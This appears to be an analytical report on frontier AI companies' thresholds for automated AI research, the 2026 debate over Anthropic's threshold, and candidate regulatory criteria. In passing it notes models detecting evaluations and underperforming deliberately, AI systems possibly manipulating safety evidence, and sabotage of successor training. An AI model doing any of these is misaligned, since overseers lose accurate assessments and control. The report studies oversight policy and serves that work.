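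The High level is hard to measure directly because someone would have to compare researchers who use the model with researchers who have human assistants, and both with the same people's work in 2024. OpenAI relies on evaluations instead. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has one section on evaluations for the High level and another on "additional informational assessments".

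Evaluations can also understate a model's abilities if the model detects that it is being tested. Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI responds to deliberate underperformance by finding a better way to draw out the model's abilities, or by assuming a cautious upper bound on them.

The same verdict shows that a halt can be short. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which the 2025 framework requires the same halt as for self-improvement, but it released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Under the 2025 wording, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate.

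### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In principle this includes research in fields such as energy and weapons development, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. AI can meet the threshold in two ways.

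One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, a model that did the same job for $2.5 million a year would be within that limit.

The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.
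2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so their product, effective compute, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9²). If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold (3³). Algorithmic progress would therefore need to be three times as fast, which is the top of the range in the first step of Cotra's calculation.

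On the same scale, the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level would be a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, in a year. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but Anthropic's threshold clearly applies much earlier.

### How the threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive and copy itself) but none for AI research. The company added one in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

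The July 2026 policy omits the entry-level step. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. A separate threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating the training of their successors.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy on what happens when a model reaches a certain threshold. Semafor describes the old policy as requiring Anthropic to stop training such a model unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

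In April, Anthropic clarified its wording on doubled progress after readers found it unclear. Its July revision covered a harder case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to half its earlier pace and AI restores it to the full pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out AI's contribution.

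That is reasonable if the main worry is having less time to respond to new dangers. It does less to address the worry that people understand and control less of the research, since AI would do much of the work in this case too.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers will modify a threshold once they cross it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's July revision narrowed the threshold, and METR later judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by a date one week after the revision took effect. No public evidence shows that the revision determined the verdict, and Anthropic published both the change and its reason. The company said it wants the threshold to mark the point where AI begins to improve itself dramatically, and admitted that it had struggled to turn this idea into a workable test.

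### Capabilities, roles and rates

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a comparable pair of levels. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The framework does not give a number for "substantially".

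The three companies' thresholds measure a capability, a role that AI can fill or a rate of progress.

| What it measures | Threshold | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | a superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Role | OpenAI, High | as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| Role | Google DeepMind, automation | any team working on improving AI, at similar cost |
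| Role | Anthropic, replacement | all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
| Rate | Google DeepMind, acceleration | substantially faster than in the past |
| Rate | Anthropic, acceleration | twice the rate without AI, observed or expected |
| Rate | OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | five times the 2024 rate for several months |

A developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it. A rate of progress is harder for a model to fake, because it depends on what the company achieves, but it takes months to observe and may have other causes. The first use of Anthropic's threshold showed that it has both problems.

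### From "not yet" to "met"

The dispute began with Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, and the company changed its position within three months. Most of the later statements come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of that filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

| Date (2026) | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI had sped up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
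| 26 October | First share-offering document | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
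| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

METR had read the private version of the August report. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the public version understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the figure of 1.97 as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

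The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In Anthropic's example, it corresponds to 76-fold versus 81-fold growth in a year, while METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable method was used. METR also did not insist that Anthropic's verdict was wrong. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

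Whether the threshold has been met also depends on what "the rate we'd expect" without AI means. Cotra takes METR's doubling, which METR thinks AI probably caused, as enough to meet it. That is correct if the expected rate is the old trend. It may be incorrect if the expected rate is how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI, because other changes have sped the company up too. On METR's rough figures, AI has multiplied today's rate by only about 1.7, as calculated earlier, which is less than a doubling. On this second reading, if AI still caused 80% of the increase, progress would have to be almost 2.7 times as fast as before to meet the threshold.

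The policy's wording supports both readings. The second condition requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would be unnecessary if the first condition already excluded every other cause. But Anthropic's note on the July revision discusses progress that is no faster than before yet much faster than it would be without AI, which suggests that Anthropic is also considering how fast progress would be today without AI. A worked example covering both baselines would settle the question.

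### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic based its November finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy permits this because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Zinner points out that the finding is therefore compatible with the system card published a day earlier, which assessed only Claude Mythos 5.2. That model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

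Allowing expectations to count partly answers the criticism that rate thresholds apply too late. Benchmark scores reflect the quality of research done some months earlier, and Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. A company that waited for the scores would be using the faster research process before it strengthened its safeguards.

But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing, or state how much acceleration it expected and when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might not have been able to tell whether the expectation was sound even if they had seen it.

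The announcement was also easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate notice on Anthropic's news or policy pages, though the company had promised further reports. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

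### What Anthropic now has to do

If the threshold is met, Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It wants its own testers to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

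Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They include protection against most of the world's best-resourced attackers and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In two situations, the policy requires Anthropic to delay until its safeguards are good enough. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and it has not matched their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race with less careful rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other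 cases but does not commit to doing so.

### Who decides

Both companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on each risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

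A company can delay or soften a finding that goes against its interests. An independent check is harder to get when it matters most, because AI may by then have done much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic warns that AI systems could manipulate such evidence and recommends treating it with suspicion. Its August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

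Anthropic's main response is external review. The company must commission a review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive an almost unredacted report and publish their disagreements, including any about whether the redactions were justified. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can also request a review at other times.

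A review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold or the Trust asks for one, so a company that wrongly concluded it had not crossed the threshold would avoid the automatic check. In practice, Anthropic gave METR access before declaring the threshold met. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected the company to revise the public version. Review can therefore improve the company's reasoning, but the reviewer cannot overturn its decision.

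Critics can also fairly object that the companies don't define important terms, such as "significant" contributions from AI. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because, it said, they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These are good reasons to let the tests change but weaker reasons to leave the baseline vague, because the company could fix the comparison period and still update its benchmarks.

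Anthropic also says the best long-term solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. If governments took on that role, they would need definitions that work in law.

### Whether a tuning run fits the words

Suppose a developer runs a TPE program overnight to choose the learning rate for its next language model. The program improves an AI system without supervision, but it meets none of the thresholds in the table because it cannot do a researcher's whole job and does not greatly affect the pace of progress.

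OpenAI's general description of the category is much broader than its two thresholds. It covers an AI system's ability to "accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability". If the tuning program counts as an AI system, it arguably fits the first half of that description, as does Google's 2016 architecture search. The optimisers that trained one another in 2021 fit both halves. A bill that used this description without the two thresholds would regulate a lot of routine work.

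OpenAI has a further test that helps to exclude older tools. It tracks a category only if the severe harm is new, meaning that people without access to frontier AI could not cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Bayesian optimisation and architecture search were both widely available by then. A law could not rely on the date alone, though, because a slightly better tuning program written in 2026 would count as new while doing the same job as the older ones.

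Adding "without human intervention" would not solve the problem either, because the overnight run needs none. The word "recursive" has the same problem unless the law defines it. A tuning program can help train a language model that later writes a better tuning program, which is recursive on a loose reading.

Anthropic's acceleration threshold avoids this difficulty because it depends on the effect of automation, whatever the tool. If a classical tuning program doubled the rate of AI progress and further acceleration seemed likely, it would meet the threshold, which is reasonable. But if the threshold were written into law, a regulator would have to prove how fast a company would have progressed without AI, using records that the company holds. Even with those records, Anthropic and METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

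## Testing criteria for a threshold on past and present cases

Most criteria for telling self-improvement from routine automation do badly on past cases. Some would have raised false alarms before 2020, and others would trigger only after people had given up much of their control over research. A pair of indicators does better. The early one measures how much researchers depend on AI, and the late one measures how fast a company's models improve.

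### Published ways of drawing the line

The Institute for Security and Technology counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the improved system makes further improvements, so that the gains compound. A tuning program fails this test because finding a better learning rate for a language model does not make the program better at tuning. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article from the institute's project, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These questions are separate because recursive self-improvement can be real and still harmless, as it was when optimisers trained one another in 2021.

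The definition also depends on what counts as the system. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. When AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, the "self" could have been the AlphaEvolve program, the Gemini models that power it or Google's whole research organisation. A threshold has to specify which of these it covers before anyone can measure whether that system is improving faster.

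According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, "recursive self-improvement" often means full automation, with no human intervention. The institute uses a separate term, "AI R&D automation", for the growing delegation of research to AI. It says AI companies have not reached full automation because people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

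Some researchers doubt that there is a sharp threshold. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One professor expected the route to automated research to look like "auto ML", a "humongous search" over every setting that affects a model. On that view, today's agents continue what Google was doing in 2016. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound, with sixteen expressing some doubt. Another 157 people were invited but did not take part, so the interviews show the range of opinion better than they show how common each view is.

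Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Full automation requires both, so direct evidence of it may appear only shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest tracking how quickly AI advances through the lower levels.

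In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a rule for doing this. If a research activity crosses a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. The report leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and offers only illustrations, such as the pace of improvement on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, or an AI-designed method of breaking a major encryption system. These measure speed or danger, and neither requires deciding how much of the research was automated.

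The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Fist and colleagues describe, would instead require reports on internal models that have materially accelerated or automated AI research "when unprompted". That phrase excludes an overnight tuning run, because a person has to start it. But it may also exclude a powerful research agent that is following its developer's instructions.

### Eight candidate criteria

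These proposals, together with the controls that architecture-search researchers learned to use, suggest eight criteria.

1. **Search space.** The software can make changes that people did not list in advance.
2. **Goal.** The software chooses what to improve and how to score it.
3. **Baseline.** The gain exceeds what random search and a well-tuned older method achieve with the same compute.
4. **Replication.** An outside team gets a similar result.
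5. **Transfer.** The gain carries over to larger models. One of the interviewees proposed a demanding version, in which AI invents a new approach to post-training and verifies it on models of about 30 billion weights.
6. **Coverage.** AI leads most of the research work, from choosing questions to judging results.
7. **Feedback.** The improved system makes the next improvement faster than its predecessor would have.
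8. **Net progress.** AI progress speeds up by more than the growth in compute explains.

The scores below are the author's judgements and do not come from the sources. "Unknown" means the public evidence does not settle the point.

| Criterion | Zoph and Le's search (2016) | VeLO (2022) | AlphaEvolve (2025) | autoresearch (2026) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
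| Goal | No | No | No | No | No |
| Baseline | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Replication | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Transfer | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Feedback | No | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Net progress | No | No | No | No | Partly |

Several of these scores are debatable. Zoph and Le's search gets "partly" for transfer because the transfer of designs to ImageNet came in the 2017 follow-up. VeLO beat a well-tuned rival on small tasks but not on large ones. The best agent on Karpathy's script clearly beat random search but tied with TPE.

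Anthropic gets "partly" for coverage because Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August. OpenAI may be in a similar position. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, while people still directed the experiments. Anthropic gets "partly" for net progress because METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though growth in experiment compute may explain some of it. METR thinks AI was the main cause, which suggests that newer models help more than older ones did, but nobody has published a controlled comparison, so feedback stays "unknown".

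Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because autoresearch has three yeses and Anthropic has two, even though autoresearch is one small program that tunes a model much smaller than the agent itself. The baseline, replication and transfer criteria test whether a reported gain is real, but not how much of the research AI is doing. A regulator should use them to check the evidence for claims of automated discovery, and use coverage, feedback and net progress to decide when safeguards apply.

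Replication would be a particularly bad trigger. Outsiders could repeat Karpathy's experiment because he published the code, but AI companies keep their best methods secret. If a threshold required outside replication, companies could avoid triggering it by not publishing their methods.

### False alarms before 2020

Systems from the AutoML era would have repeatedly met criteria that judge a single result. Ritter's program beat a specialist's hand tuning in 1991, and NASNet's cells, found using tiny photographs, also worked on ImageNet in 2017. Combining criteria would not have helped much. Regularised evolution beat random search in separate studies in 2018 and 2019, and a larger version of its best network set an ImageNet record, but the method only chose network structures.

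AlphaGo would have met a loosely worded feedback criterion in 2016, when tuned versions of it produced better training data for later versions. People still chose what to tune and designed each new version.

Language-model progress appeared to speed up from 2017, more likely because of the hand-designed Transformer than because of architecture search. A regulator who looked only at speed could also have been misled into crediting architecture search.

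The search-space criterion would not have flagged any of the well-known architecture searches, since people had listed the options in each. But it does flag autoresearch, which anyone with a suitable GPU can run overnight. The criterion distinguishes new automation from old, which is useful in a definition, but it doesn't show whether the automation is dangerous.

### Triggers that come too late

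The goal criterion has the opposite problem. If safeguards wait until AI chooses its own research goals, people will already have given up the decision that gives them the most control. Defining self-improvement as full automation has the same drawback. Field describes that stage as the point where removing human oversight improves the results. A company could test for this by running matched projects with and without human direction. But a positive result would give the company a strong commercial reason to remove people from the process just when the safeguards were due to start.

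Net progress is also a late sign of a change of pace, because the change takes time to stand out from the noise. Suppose a company's capability index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. The index then rises above its old trend by another 1.25 points each month. If the company waits for a gap of 6 points before it accepts that the change is real, it waits about five months. In that time, its models improve as much as they would have in about ten months at the old pace.

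Such delays are serious because safeguards take a long time to build. Based on a workshop with 20 participants, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

### If the difference is only one of degree

Some people would drop most of these criteria and measure only speed. They argue that if faster progress is what leaves society too little time to respond, it does not matter which tool caused it. A compiler, a tuning program and a research agent all save researchers time, so to them any line between these tools looks arbitrary. One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that self-improvement seemed "much more gradual" than the usual all-or-nothing picture. Another expected that AI might reach a fixed capability threshold and that this would turn out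 to be "not that big of a deal".

The premise is largely right, but a difference of degree can still include a tipping point. In the series given earlier, where each advance leads to another r times its size, the total is 10 times the first advance when r = 0.9 and 100 times when r = 0.99, but it grows without limit once r reaches 1. Gradual improvement in the tools can therefore change the outcome completely. However, published estimates of r are too uncertain to serve as a trigger.

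Speed also doesn't measure human oversight. One company might double its research pace by buying chips and hiring people who review every experiment, while another keeps its old pace but lets AI agents write, run and review nearly everything. A threshold based on speed would apply only to the first company, though people at the second would understand much less of their own research. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by setting separate thresholds for automating most research and for rapid improvement, and they note that the two need not be reached at the same time.

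The share of automated work is not a sufficient criterion either. Toner and colleagues describe four possible futures: progress could accelerate explosively, fizzle out because research yields too little further improvement, stall at tasks that AI cannot do, or keep creating new kinds of work for people. The share of automated tasks could rise in all four, and only later measurements of the speed of progress would show which one was happening.

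### If speed is a lagging sign

The opposite objection is that a threshold should depend on what AI can do, because waiting for progress to speed up means waiting too long. Toner and colleagues support part of this. They treat benchmarks as leading indicators, because a model has a capability before people adopt it, and information about research inside companies as a trailing indicator.

Capability test results, however, vary widely with the task and the human comparison. Fist and colleagues report that in Anthropic's experiment on an open safety problem, agents achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in about the same time, five to seven days. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a much weaker result from October. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best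 attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

The different human baselines may explain much of the contrast. Anthropic's agents competed with what two people could do in a week, while Owen and Bye's competed with a finished method that had worked well enough to publish, which most research ideas never do. Each test also covers a single problem, so a threshold based on either would depend heavily on who picked the problem.

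The second kind of test is still a promising warning sign for the upper rungs of the ladder. But each problem is useful only briefly, because later models may learn the answer from the published paper. An assessor would need a steady supply of new methods, and would have to test models on several at a time to tell general ability from one lucky match.

A forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it is connected to the risk behind it. For example, a company's progress might speed up greatly through AI that is excellent at engineering but poor at invention. A test of invention would then not be triggered even as progress doubled, and the warning meant to come early would come after the late one. The early indicator should therefore measure how much AI helps with research of any kind.

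### Pairing an early and a late indicator

Clymer and colleagues' first threshold is a good starting point for the early indicator. It applies when a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so using one as a trigger goes further than they did.

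The test compares removing AI agents with laying off half the staff. If the agents multiply researchers' output by S, removing them cuts output to 1/S of its current level, while laying off half the staff cuts it to about 1/2, so AI passes when S is above 2. The test has to be restricted to AI agents, since giving up compilers would cripple any software company. Classical AutoML would have fallen well short, because many researchers were tuning by hand anyway.

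A company could estimate S by randomly assigning some projects to run without agents. The estimate would probably be somewhat high, because people who have relied on agents for a year may work more slowly without them than they once did.

A mark of 2 would give little warning. Respondents to METR's survey said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. If these answers are accurate, S reached 2 only four months before July 2026, by which time METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. S would have reached a mark of 1.5, equivalent to losing a third of the staff, around July 2025 if the gain grew at a steady percentage rate. Such self-reports are unreliable, so the dates only illustrate the trade-off between earlier warning and more false alarms.

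The late indicator would be net progress. Algorithmic efficiency already leaves out training compute, so the remaining step is to subtract the effect of growth in experiment compute. In Tadepalli's model, that compute has a weight of 0.45, which gives

$$\text{net acceleration}=\frac{g_{\text{now}}-0.45\,k_{\text{now}}}{g_{\text{before}}-0.45\,k_{\text{before}}}$$

where g is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and k is the yearly growth in experiment compute, both as natural logarithms. Suppose efficiency used to grow threefold a year and now grows ninefold, which is a doubling of the rate. If experiment compute used to grow twofold and now grows eightfold, the net acceleration is (2.20 − 0.94)/(1.10 − 0.31), or about 1.6. A company should publish the figure before the adjustment as well, since it may have bought the extra compute only because AI could make use of it.

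In this example, the early mark is S = 1.5 and the late mark is a net acceleration of 2 for two successive quarters.

| | Net acceleration below 2 | Net acceleration of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **S below 1.5** | Routine reporting | An investigation of other causes, such as a human discovery |
| **S of 1.5 or more** | Monthly measurements, logs of AI research, outside review and work on stronger security | The stronger safeguards take effect |

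The early indicator can tolerate some false alarms because the response to it is mostly measurement and preparation, which are useful even if no acceleration follows. Almost all of Field and colleagues' interviewees favoured measures based on transparency, but they were divided over red lines. The late indicator leads to more disruptive measures, so it needs stronger evidence.

The two indicators give sensible results on the cases in the table. Zoph and Le's search, VeLO, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving and autoresearch would each have fallen far short of both marks. If the Transformer had pushed the late indicator over its mark, the early one would have stayed low, and an investigation would have found that the cause was a human invention. At Anthropic, the early indicator would probably have passed its mark well before November 2026. The late one would be close to its mark, and the result would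 depend on how fast experiment compute had grown.

This is weak evidence for the pair, because its design and marks were chosen with these cases in mind. Judging it by the same cases is like judging the courier firm's model by its training error. A fairer test would be to fix the marks now and apply them to companies and years that weren't used to choose them.

Fixing the marks in advance could also help people agree on a rule when they disagree about the future. Fist and colleagues suggest that part of the dispute over pacing comes from different predictions about how much acceleration is possible, and that concrete thresholds might allow a compromise. Someone who expects progress to level off should also expect the late indicator to stay below its mark, and so should expect the rule to require little of them beyond the reporting.
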